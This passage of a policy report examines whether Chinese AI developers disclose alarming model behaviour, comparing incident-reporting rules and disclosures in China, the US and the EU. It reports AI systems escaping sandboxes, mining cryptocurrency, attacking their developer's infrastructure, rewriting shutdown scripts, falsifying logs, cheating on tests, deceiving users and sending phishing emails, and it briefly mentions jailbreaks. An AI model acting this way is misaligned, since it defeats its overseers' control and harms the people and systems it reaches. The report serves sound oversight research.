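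The company can therefore fix the password, correct the model's training and tell no one, probably without breaking any of these rules. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that China should close this gap by passing binding rules on advanced AI at least as strong as California's. But according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not rushed to add binding law since it issued its generative AI rules. It has worked largely through TC260, the standards committee, whose documents are easier to update and usually harder to enforce.

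### What the state can find out for itself

A company's silence matters less if officials can test its models themselves. The common safety test that Chinese authorities began to build in July 2026 should let the industry ministry compare developers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, already tests models, and the CAC's teams question chatbots before registration. These tests can catch a model that gives forbidden answers or leaks data. The problem the engineer found would be harder to catch, because finding it took a long task, a stray password and a look at the model's activity records.

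Official testers may soon look more closely at such behaviour. In the spring of 2026, TC260 published a 90-page report on AI agents that maps 11 security threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. Most of the report concerns near-term problems such as data leaks and the unauthorised use of tools. It also calls for limits on what agents may do on their own and for ways to intervene in a running system. A standard including these measures could lead official testers to check for the behaviour in the example, but it would still not require the company to report what it had seen before the test.

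Chinese researchers have already reported this kind of behaviour without being required to. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the state-owned operator China Mobile gave ten leading models tasks they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time, according to AI Safety in China. Some models that believed they might be shut down falsified logs and hid errors. A Fudan University team found that weaker agents tended to do harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised what they were doing. Officials can learn from these papers that the general problem exists, but not which company saw it in which unreleased model or what the company did about it.

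Inspectors could ask for that information, and few Chinese companies would refuse them. But an inspection can depend heavily on what the company has written down. Under GB/T 45654-2025, for example, assessors check training data by sampling at least 10 percent of the company's own screening records. That works if the records are complete, but an assessor who samples a file of reported anomalies will not find one that an engineer dismissed as a bug and never reported.

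The testers also have ties to the companies. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Regulators need the companies' expertise because the companies know best which tests are practical, but the companies also have an interest in tests they can pass. CAICT is considering whether to open a centre that would review the ethics of AI projects for other institutions. If the centre came to depend on developers' fees, it would face some of the same temptation as the private air-monitoring firms.

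### Campaigns and closed files

A duty to report changes behaviour only if companies expect someone to enforce it. The CAC often enforces its internet rules through campaigns, such as one in 2025 against the misuse of AI, in which officials concentrate on one kind of offence for a few months and then move to another. Campaigns are better suited to offences that officials can find by searching, such as an unregistered app, than to a duty that arises once, without warning, inside a company. A company might report minor incidents diligently during a campaign and stop when it ends, much as coal plants cleaned up only while Beijing's inspectors were present.

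Enforcement also varies by company. Cheng and Lim describe selective local oversight, so a favoured company can probably expect gentler treatment. CSET doubts that the stricter parts of GB/T 45654-2025 are enforceable when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. But the Log4j case shows that the ministry will punish even one of the country's largest companies when it thinks it should have been told about a flaw. It acted within two weeks of learning about the flaw, which by then was known worldwide. Nobody outside the state can say how often companies miss the two-day deadline for flaws that never make the news.

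Unpredictable enforcement can raise or lower the threshold at which companies report problems. A company that cannot tell whether regulators will notice a problem may stay silent and hope they don't. But one that fears arbitrary punishment may report more than the law requires, particularly if reporting takes little effort and the minister's goodwill is valuable. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the news. A company risks little by reporting a flaw in someone else's software, but it could lose a launch by reporting that its own flagship model hid what it was doing.

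Even when companies do report, the public may not find out. The incident measure does not require the CAC to publish the reports it receives, and incidents that involve state secrets follow separate guidelines. If officials decided that a leading AI model was a matter of national security, a report about it could be handled under those guidelines and kept secret. The industry ministry did publish a warning about Log4j on 17 December 2021, but Apache had released its fix a week earlier. Secrecy can be justified, since details of an unfixed flaw help attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from counting reports, comparing companies or knowing whether a regulator received no reports or received many and did not publish them.

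## What Chinese AI developers have disclosed about their models

Chinese developers have sometimes published alarming findings that no rule clearly required them to report. A team linked to Alibaba did so in December 2025, in a case similar to the hypothetical model that used a stray password. But most Chinese models come out without any published safety results, and it is hard to tell whether their developers found no problems, found some and didn't report them, or never tested for them.

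### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper, reports that an AI agent called ROME acted outside its sandboxes during training. Sandboxes are closed environments meant to keep an agent's mistakes away from other systems. ROME writes software and carries out other tasks on a computer. Part of its training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score.

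Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers being used to train an AI agent, including attempts to reach internal parts of the network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The training team first suspected an ordinary security problem, either a wrong network setting or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the alert times with its own records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and it found from the logs that the agent had started these actions itself.

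The ROME agent took processors away from training to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have given someone a way past the firewall and which the team considered the most striking episode. Nobody had told ROME to do either of these things, and its tasks did not require them. The team called them side effects of reinforcement learning. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* cautions against treating them as conscious decisions, and suggests that ROME's training data may have included material about mining.

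Suspecting an intruder was reasonable. If the alerts had come only once, Alibaba would probably have closed the case as a break-in, without anyone hiding anything. It also helped that the alarm came from the cloud company's firewall and not from the training team's own measurements, much as the air monitors' readings bypassed city officials. A start-up without a separate security system might have noticed the mining only when its computing bill went up.

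The account fills about a page of a long paper, in a section on training data. The team left it out of the abstract, and in the introduction credited the project's tools with "strong sandbox isolation". The team gave no dates or number of episodes, and mentioned a statistical analysis of the incidents without including the figures. It did explain its remedy, which was to build practice tasks with hidden security traps, produce safe solutions to them and prepare these as training material for the agent. It also called for "sustained community attention" to the problem.

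The team uploaded the paper on 31 December 2025, but few people outside the field seem to have noticed it for two months. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* appeared on 7 March 2026, and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) followed two days later. Semafor reported that alarms went off and ROME was stopped, a simpler account than the team's, which included repeated violations and a wrong first guess. Axios got no immediate reply from the team or from Alibaba. Chinese regulators do not appear to have commented publicly, and it is not known whether Alibaba told them privately.

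A finding can therefore be public without reaching anyone who would act on it. To learn about ROME from the paper, a CAC official would have had to get to page 15 of an English-language report on training methods.

### MiniMax's account of M4

MiniMax made a much more conspicuous disclosure when it launched M4 in December 2026. MiniMax (2026) calls M4 the most intelligent model it has ever trained and places it at the frontier of both Chinese and open models. The company also reported some hazardous abilities it had seen in tests and during reinforcement learning, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

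M4 broke peer-reviewed encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks. It found and repaired serious flaws in open-source software without relying on earlier reports of them. It also combined several flaws to escape a sandbox, gain greater control over an outside machine and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company strengthened its defences in response. MiniMax restricted some abilities in the general release and said it would offer them to a limited number of approved research institutions in China.

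It is unclear from this account whether anyone told M4 to attack the company. If testers did, the attacks show that M4 has a dangerous skill. If M4 attacked on its own initiative while working on something else, it did what ROME had done, but with far greater ability. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because MiniMax describes training with sandboxes on a scale of millions. No staff could watch that many, so a company would learn of an escape only if an automatic alarm caught it or the damage appeared elsewhere.

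A company that calls its model dangerous is also advertising it, and M4's discovery of previously unknown software flaws will appeal to buyers who want a model that can find them. The cryptographic claims are the easiest to check. An internal model had helped MiniMax find attacks on experimental encryption schemes, and the company had already released papers and code for them in November, according to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026). Any cryptographer can test whether those attacks work. Outsiders have no comparable way to check what M4 did to MiniMax's own servers, and foreign testers will not get access to the restricted abilities.

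Global Times' approval of the disclosure may matter as much as the disclosure itself. Ma's article quotes Liu Wei, a laboratory director at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who said the new caution "highlights the transparency and responsibility of Chinese companies". It also complains that foreigners exaggerate the risks of Chinese open models. Other companies could conclude that they may announce a hazard once they have contained it, but they would have less encouragement to announce one they had not contained or to welcome a foreign laboratory's findings.

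### DeepSeek's risk policy

DeepSeek releases most of its models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them without the company's help. On 3 December 2026, the company published a 12-page summary of how it will decide which future models to release this way. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists the four dangers the summary covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control comes closest to alarming model behaviour, because it includes models that copy or improve themselves and models that people can no longer reliably steer or shut down.

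For each danger, DeepSeek compares a new model with those already available. A model is in tier L1 if it is less capable than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek can release it after the usual safety assessment. It is in L2 if it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones, which people can use only through their developers' services. For an L2 model, DeepSeek has to reduce the risks, analyse how close the model comes to certain red lines and get its ethics committee's approval. A model that matches the leading closed ones is in L3. DeepSeek may release its weights only if the analysis finds a safety margin below the red lines, and it must document that margin internally.

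If a new DeepSeek model scores 60 on a test of hacking skill, while the best open model scores 55 and the best closed one 80, it is in L2. If a competitor then releases an open model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, even though its hacking skill hasn't changed. The rule makes some sense, because attackers could use the competitor's model instead, but it also lets the least careful company in the industry lower DeepSeek's standards.

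DeepSeek's tests are more demanding than those in the national standard for chatbots. The company will test what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the safeguards work, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that is also inclined to. For every model it plans to release openly, DeepSeek will run the tests without the filters that surround its online service, because people who download the weights do not get those filters.

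About a week earlier, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did so in 40 percent of trials without the filters and 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy is probably too detailed for DeepSeek to have written within a week, so the test is unlikely to have prompted it. But a Chinese organisation published an alarming result about the country's best-known AI company and identified the company by name.

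The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as security, legal affairs, product and operations, and it can invite outside experts. Chinese rules have required companies to set up ethics committees since spring 2026, so DeepSeek's decision to create one was not purely voluntary. The policy also separates the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases, which should make it easier for evaluators to report bad news. But unless the committee invites outside experts, everyone involved works for the company, which would lose from a delayed release.

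None of the press accounts mentions a promise to report incidents or dangerous findings to a regulator, another developer or the public, though a short article could have left one out. The written record for L3 models stays inside the company. Yicai Global calls the whole policy internal, and ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full analysis of safety margins.

DeepSeek will, however, publish a model card (the document that describes a model on its release), which must confirm which risks the company evaluated and explain why it went ahead. In Dye's model of disclosure, firms can hide a bad result by letting outsiders think they never checked, and the card would prevent DeepSeek from doing this. But a model that DeepSeek holds back may never get a card. If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the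 dangerous ability, ifeng reports. Any of these could keep people safe while leaving the public, and perhaps the state, unaware of the risk.

It will take time to see whether DeepSeek follows its policy. The policy relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits, so outsiders will struggle to show that the company broke it. Liu doubts more generally that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. Still, the policy brings DeepSeek closer to an international practice. Leading Western companies widely supported an earlier set of voluntary commitments under which developers were to identify red lines and plan what to do if a model crossed them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

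### Counting published safety results

Single cases cannot show what companies usually disclose, so several organisations have tried to count disclosures. The largest count comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results that it could match to a specific model, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

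SemiAnalysis found model-specific safety results for 31 of 857 releases, or 3.6 percent. Only nine of the 31 had results by launch day, so people were usually already using the model when its results came out. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably came with some statement about safety but no results for that particular model.

These figures show that publication is rare, but not that it is rarer than elsewhere, because the reported count covers only Chinese companies. It also weights every release equally, so a minor variant counts as much as a flagship model with millions of users. The count goes back to 2021, so years when almost nobody published such tests could obscure a recent improvement.

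A count of safety test results can miss the most revealing disclosures. ROME's team described an incident and its remedy rather than a safety test score, so a strict coder might record no safety result for ROME. A company could be counted among the 31 for publishing a good score on refusing dangerous questions, even if it left out that its model had escaped from a sandbox. The count measures how often companies publish test results, and bad news may be only a small part of what they publish.

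The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) compares thirty American and Chinese companies on whether they publish detailed information about new risks involving their products, services or customers. Sixty percent of the American companies did, and none of the Chinese companies did.

A gap that wide is unlikely to come from coding alone, but the question is only loosely about alarming model behaviour. A company that regularly reports how criminals misuse its chatbot could qualify without disclosing anything its own models did in training. The study came out on 17 December 2025, two weeks before the ROME paper and a year before the disclosures by MiniMax and DeepSeek, so its finding of zero would be harder to defend now. The publisher is also not neutral, since the American think tank's AI project exists to argue that the "open world", led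 by the United States, must win the AI race. This gives the authors a reason to prefer definitions that American companies meet, though it does not make the figures wrong.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, grades companies on a wider range of practices, including how they disclose risks and whether they publish whistleblower policies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), which uses evidence up to 8 November 2025, finds that even the strongest companies lack concrete safeguards and independent oversight, and that the rest are far behind on basic transparency. The institute wants stricter limits on AI, so it has reason to judge every company harshly, but it has less reason than the American Security Project to favour one country.

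The index's results also depend on what its evaluators decide to count. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), a page from the July edition, lists Chinese law in its entries for the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. One rule requires generative AI providers to tell the authorities when they detect illegal content or misuse. The evaluators left out laws on cybersecurity and data, although they noted that Chinese companies often have to report incidents quickly.

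Listing those laws avoids treating a company as unaccountable merely because it has published no procedure of its own. But a legal duty is not evidence of compliance, and this one mainly covers content and misuse by users. A later version of the Future of Life Institute's page has the entry "No information found" for Anthropic's incident reporting procedure. That entry would fit both a company with no procedure and one that keeps an excellent procedure private.

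### What silence could mean

A developer that publishes nothing about alarming behaviour in a model may never have tested for it, may have found nothing and seen no reason to say so, or may have found something and told only the state. A fourth possibility is that it found something and told nobody, which is the only case that involves concealment from Beijing.

There is some evidence for each of the first three. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It noted that Z.ai had reported no results for agent security, meaning how well an agent resists attempts to hijack it. CAISI then ran its own tests with 31 publicly known attacks. This filled the gap in the public record, but it could not show whether Z.ai had run similar tests without publishing the results.

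DeepSeek, by contrast, seems to have tested without publishing the results. According to DIGITIMES, unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of severe risks, but the evaluation's scope and timing remain unknown. Experts cited in the same article think Chinese companies keep such information confidential partly because Beijing is wary of AI's dangers and the companies do not want to damage market confidence. If so, officials' concern about AI safety could make companies disclose less publicly, even where it encourages them to test more.

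The state also withholds some of what it knows about the models' safety. In July 2025, CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, rated two of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu as high-risk, but it mostly published its results without naming the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A survey of only the companies' publications would have missed these tests.

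No Chinese developer is publicly known to have found alarming behaviour in a model and hidden it from regulators. This is weak evidence that such concealment does not happen, because successful concealment would not become public. The closest parallel is the Log4j software flaw, which Alibaba reported late to the ministry, but Alibaba had told the software's maker, and the flaw soon became public.

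Public counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. SemiAnalysis would have counted the same 813 silent releases whether developers had tested 100 of them, found alarming behaviour in 20 and told the CAC about all 20, or had tested 600, found it in 120 and told nobody.

An analyst might think there is a 40 percent chance that a silent company never tested, a 30 percent chance that it tested and found nothing, a 20 percent chance that it found a problem and told only the state, and a 10 percent chance that it found one and told nobody. The company would be silent in all four cases, so its silence gives the analyst no reason to change these probabilities or any earlier beliefs about China. This may be why people with opposite views can cite the same count.

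About 95 percent of releases come with no safety disclosure, so a developer that says nothing does not stand out, and buyers have no particular reason to suspect it. Its silence might be more informative if other developers disclosed more. The unravelling that Milgrom and Grossman described has not happened for these models.

More than one explanation can also apply to the same model. The state may have extensive test results on forbidden content from a chatbot's registration, while the developer never checked whether the model would resist being shut down. For many of the 813 releases, this seems more likely than a cover-up, because the law requires content tests and, until recently, few people expected any others. This is a guess about typical models, and the few most capable ones may differ.

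Other records could settle the question for a particular model. Dated test logs would show what the developer knew and when, and the CAC's files would show what the developer reported to it. If an outside laboratory later found the same behaviour, that would prove that the developer could have found it, but not that it did. Employees could provide the missing details if they were free to talk.

### Why a team would publish bad news

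ROME's team had little to lose by disclosing the incident. The team had a remedy to describe, so the incident became part of the paper's contribution and not just an embarrassment. A vivid account of an agent escaping its limits also explained why the new safety training was necessary. Researchers in this field get credit for noticing unexpected behaviour, including misbehaviour.

The team also had little to lose commercially. ROME was an open research model built on Alibaba's Qwen, not the company's flagship, and no customer is known to have suffered. The team released the model and had already used it in one of its own products, so disclosure did not delay a launch. Hiding the episode would have been harder than usual because Alibaba Cloud's security system had recorded it. China also has no rule that clearly forbids a company from publishing such an account. Its restrictions on publishing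 software vulnerabilities cover flaws in products, and the team described its own model's behaviour without giving details that would help an attacker.

MiniMax's motives were probably more commercial. The abilities that made M4 hazardous also made it impressive, and the company could present the restrictions as a sign of responsibility. Investors can also encourage disclosure. Sarah Sun, who directs the AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, told DIGITIMES that American companies publish risk assessments partly to support their fundraising. If Chinese investors or foreign customers began to ask for such assessments, Chinese companies would have a similar reason to publish them.

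These cases contradict the claim that Chinese developers never volunteer bad news. They are weak evidence of how often developers do so, because outsiders would not know about a team that found the same thing as ROME's and kept quiet. They may also give a misleading idea of which findings become public. In both the ROME and M4 cases, the companies described problems that they said they had dealt with, and they gained scientific credit or publicity. A developer that discovers before a major launch that its flagship model deceives its testers, and does not know how to stop it, would have much more to lose from disclosure and no fix to show off.

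## Whether evidence about officials carries over to AI companies

Most of the evidence that people in China hide bad news from their superiors concerns mayors, hospital managers and provincial leaders. Nobody has shown that a Chinese developer hid alarming model behaviour from the state, so anyone who expects this has to infer it from how officials behave. American companies are a useful comparison because they have no Party superiors but still have many reasons to hide bad news.

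### The claim that AI disasters are likelier to start in China

The best-known version of the argument is *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), a Foreign Affairs article by Drexel and Kelley, two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argue that AI accidents are a greater danger in China than anywhere else. They draw on the example of Chernobyl, where a flawed reactor and operators' mistakes caused the 1986 accident and the Soviet authorities then made it worse. In their account, Chinese officials suppress troubling news because they could lose their positions for reporting it, and a problem that could have been contained early grows into a disaster.

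Drexel and Kelley cite the spread of HIV in the 1990s as one example, when at least a million people in China caught the virus by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. They write that local officials suppressed the evidence for years to protect their careers, and that many were promoted even after the suppression became known. An official who expects to be promoted even if a cover-up is discovered has no career reason to report a problem.

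They also argue that censorship causes "disaster amnesia" by keeping the public from learning from accidents. They connect this amnesia to a 2022 Ipsos survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Decades of rapid economic growth could explain that optimism just as well.

CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which Drexel wrote with Caleb Withers, describes an "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China". It attributes this to the Party's push to speed up AI development, its record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of news about accidents. The push for speed could cause accidents even if everyone reported honestly, so that reason is separate from the argument about concealment. In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Drexel writes that China's safety culture is deficient despite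 the government's regulations and is probably the greatest source of risk.

Local governments could make it easier for AI companies to conceal safety failures. In one scenario for how an AI treaty might fail in China, a company becomes a "regional champion" that brings its province growth and prestige. In return, local officials help it shape its safety assessments, filter what national regulators hear and delay inspections. The speech-recognition company iFlytek in Anhui and the cloud-computing centres of Guizhou already have strong local backing. Local governments in Hebei and Shandong did something similar during the air pollution campaign of the 2010s, when they underreported emissions to protect their industries.

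As an argument about reporting, this depends on four claims:

1. People who report a failure suffer for it.
2. AI developers face the same pressure as officials.
3. Their superiors cannot learn of the failure in any other way.
4. The delay makes the harm worse.

The list of past disasters is weaker evidence than it seems, because Drexel and Kelley chose cases in which an authoritarian government failed and did not count the accidents that such governments handled well or that democracies covered up. They accept that AI disasters could happen anywhere and that the United States, as the leading developer, faces a high risk of one. CNAS also recommends that the United States extend its lead over China, and a finding that Chinese AI is unusually dangerous supports that recommendation.

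### What happens to people who speak up

Some of China's most senior scientists talk openly about the dangers of AI. The newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles three of them. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety to advance as fast as capability. Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, said in a 2022 speech that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Most of the remarks in the essay were made in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they were not just meant to impress foreigners.

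The essay notes that experts can speak fairly freely while the leadership has not settled its view, and that savvy experts avoid contradicting the Party. But a general warning about AI accuses nobody, whereas an engineer who reports that a particular model deceived its testers a week before launch is accusing an employer, and perhaps also the regulator that approved the company's last product.

In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley says that whistleblowers in China have "essentially no protections" and rarely reach the public, so many potential whistleblowers probably stay silent. The 2025 health laws have since given some protection to people who report possible outbreaks to the authorities, but they do not cover AI.

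The team that published ROME's escape from its sandboxes does not seem to have suffered for it, but it had already found a remedy. People probably do suffer for reporting a problem that is specific, unresolved and damaging to someone powerful. The same is true in most large companies outside China, where a manager can punish an employee without the state's involvement.

### Private owners and attentive leaders

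Officials hide problems partly because their superiors choose who gets the next post, but a founder who controls a private company doesn't depend on superiors for a post. Beijing can also watch the leading Chinese AI developers much more closely than it can watch thousands of counties, because there are so few of them. *Red Lines*, another CNAS report (Remler 2026), counts seven: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu.

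Remler denies that private ownership makes these companies independent. A 2017 law obliges every organisation to cooperate with the intelligence services, and the generative AI rules give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Remler thinks these rules are meant for political control, which includes keeping AI systems visible to the state.

If the state can look inside AI companies, Remler's argument weakens Drexel and Kelley's, because such a state is harder to deceive than one that waits for reports. Both arguments can be right only if officials can demand information but don't know what to ask for, which is quite likely when the information concerns something a model did once, during training.

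Attention from top leaders can also discourage candour. Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese AI policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong leaders believed the country's technology and economy were. When leaders think China is behind, an executive who meets the premier will probably sense that good news is welcome. In Prendergast's model, employees slant their reports towards what the boss already believes, and a chief executive can do the same.

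Local officials may have a stronger motive to conceal bad news than the executives. If a province has only one nationally known AI company, its failure would damage a large part of the record that provincial leaders hope will get them promoted. One company's trouble matters less in Beijing or Shenzhen, which have several such companies. This motive affects only news that passes through local officials. Reports of software flaws go straight to a national platform, while most reports of network incidents go through the province.

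The promotion incentive applies to the officials around an AI company but not to the people who run it. Money can have the same effect on those people, because a company deciding whether to report a safety failure weighs the business it would lose against the consequences of being caught hiding it, just as an official weighs a lost promotion. Evidence about officials is therefore a reasonable guide to how companies behave, but it applies to American companies as much as to Chinese ones.

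### Other ways to find out

The early evidence about the Wuhan outbreak was in hospitals and laboratories that answered to the authorities, but anyone with the hardware can run many Chinese AI models. China Media Project needed about five minutes to get DeepSeek's R1 to explain how to make drugs and weapons. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave similar answers after a simple trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. Remler reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Neither the companies nor their local governments could have kept these results from Beijing.

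Outside testing has gaps, however. According to Remler, the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all late. Such tests mostly measure how easily people can misuse a model, rather than whether it deceives its own developer. Outsiders also cannot download a model before its release, when engineers are most likely to see something new. A company can also hold back the most dangerous abilities, as MiniMax did with M4.

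Beijing has well-connected scientific advisers too. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the association that presents itself as China's AI safety institute includes Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. People of that standing could do for AI what Yuen Kwok-yung and Zhong Nanshan did in January 2020, but someone inside a company would first have to tell them what had happened.

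Civil nuclear power is the best evidence that the party-state can oversee a dangerous technology. China's nuclear authorities are part of Party-led ministries, yet by most accounts they regulate the industry well, through technical competence and several layers of oversight. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects facilities in China, mainly to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use.

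Nuclear regulators can measure radiation and compare the readings with agreed limits. They also have foreign partners who may disclose problems. In June 2021, CNN reported that Framatome, a French company that services the Taishan plant in Guangdong, had warned the American government of a possible radiological threat. Two days later, the Chinese regulator acknowledged that a few fuel rods were damaged and said no radiation had leaked into the environment. The regulator already knew about the rods, so reporting within the state had worked, but the public heard about the damage only because of a foreign company's warning. AI regulators don't yet have an equivalent of the radiation meter, and Chinese developers seldom have a foreign partner inside the laboratory.

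### What a delay costs

Delay was disastrous in Wuhan because the virus kept spreading while officials waited. If infections double every week, a four-week delay means 16 times as many infections. A model that misbehaves in a laboratory doesn't spread this way. If a company discovers that its model hides mistakes, tells nobody and fixes the problem before launch, the public is no worse off, although other developers lose the chance to look for the same fault.

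Concealing a fault in an AI model becomes dangerous when the fault can spread or can no longer be removed. A company cannot recall open weights after releasing them, so a concealed fault will remain in every copy. It may also use a faulty model to write code or training data for the next one and pass the fault on. If a model copied itself to outside computers, even a few hours' delay in reporting it might matter. The analogy with epidemics is therefore good only for a few of the worst faults.

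Some researchers are trying to identify those few cases in advance. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) write in *Ahead of Beijing* that they travelled to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to present a way to detect loss of control early, with methods intelligence analysts use to anticipate crises. They found enough interest among the Chinese officials and researchers they met to think a structured dialogue was possible. A list of warning signs might help an engineer recognise which odd result to report, but the engineer would still have to be willing to report it.

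### Silence and disclosure at American companies

American developers have also made it expensive to speak up. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and the agreement barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, refused to sign. Within days, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Senators from both parties later questioned the company about its agreements.

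OpenAI's lawyers had written terms for commercial reasons that created much the same incentive to conceal bad news as a Party superior's control over promotions. The terms did not last, because at least one person was willing to accept the loss and journalists were free to publish what they learned.

In September 2026, OpenAI was more open about its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the company cancelled the launch after its own researchers raised concerns during internal tests. The model was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI had planned to launch it within days or weeks.

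Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to shelve the model to the Journal on the record. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, notes that the company's wider confirmation came after the Journal's story, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have announced the decision if a reporter hadn't asked. Still, a leading company told the public that it had found deception in a major new model shortly before launch and had no fix ready. No Chinese developer is known to have disclosed anything comparable. OpenAI may have found the admission easier because it was already working on more capable models.

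Several other disclosures that summer involved outsiders who might have reported the incidents themselves. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into another company's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) calls this the first publicly known incident of its kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three more cases, which the company had reported on 30 July, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems because an outside firm's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet.

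Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases. According to Anthropic, Claude itself reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and the search confirmed four incidents and found no others as serious. The company also gave METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate.

AISI's *Incident Report* says that Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave AI agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters for a test. The institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts between 25 and 28 July, and no known harm, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 planted malicious code in a real software project and invented online personas. The Record reports that it also sent phishing emails to real developers. The institute published its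 account on 4 August, a week after the tests ended, although the episode embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic.

When the institute published its account, its researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The Record reports that the institute asked readers to interpret the incident with caution.

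Anthropic responded that the incident showed the need for a wider discussion of how to test increasingly capable agents safely. It later announced plans to assess the model's conduct. The British institute had already made the main facts public, so Anthropic had little to gain from playing them down.

None of this proves that American companies are more honest than Chinese ones. If an American company found a similar fault in a private test and kept quiet, outsiders would know as little about it as they would in China. The string of American incidents could also mean that American models misbehave more, that they are more capable, or that more people are free to report on them.

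### Duties to report in California and the EU

American companies had no general duty to report AI safety failures until recently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China's mandate mainly covered illegal content.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the models trained with the most computing power must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law lists involve actual harm. The one exception is a model deceiving its developer to get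 around controls or monitoring, which must be reported if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

This comes closer to covering alarming model behaviour than any of the Chinese reporting duties, but the conditions are narrow. The developer of the hypothetical model that used a stray password and left it out of its summary could argue that the omission defeated no controls or had no bearing on catastrophe. GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty towards users would probably not have counted either. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders will see only anonymised summaries.

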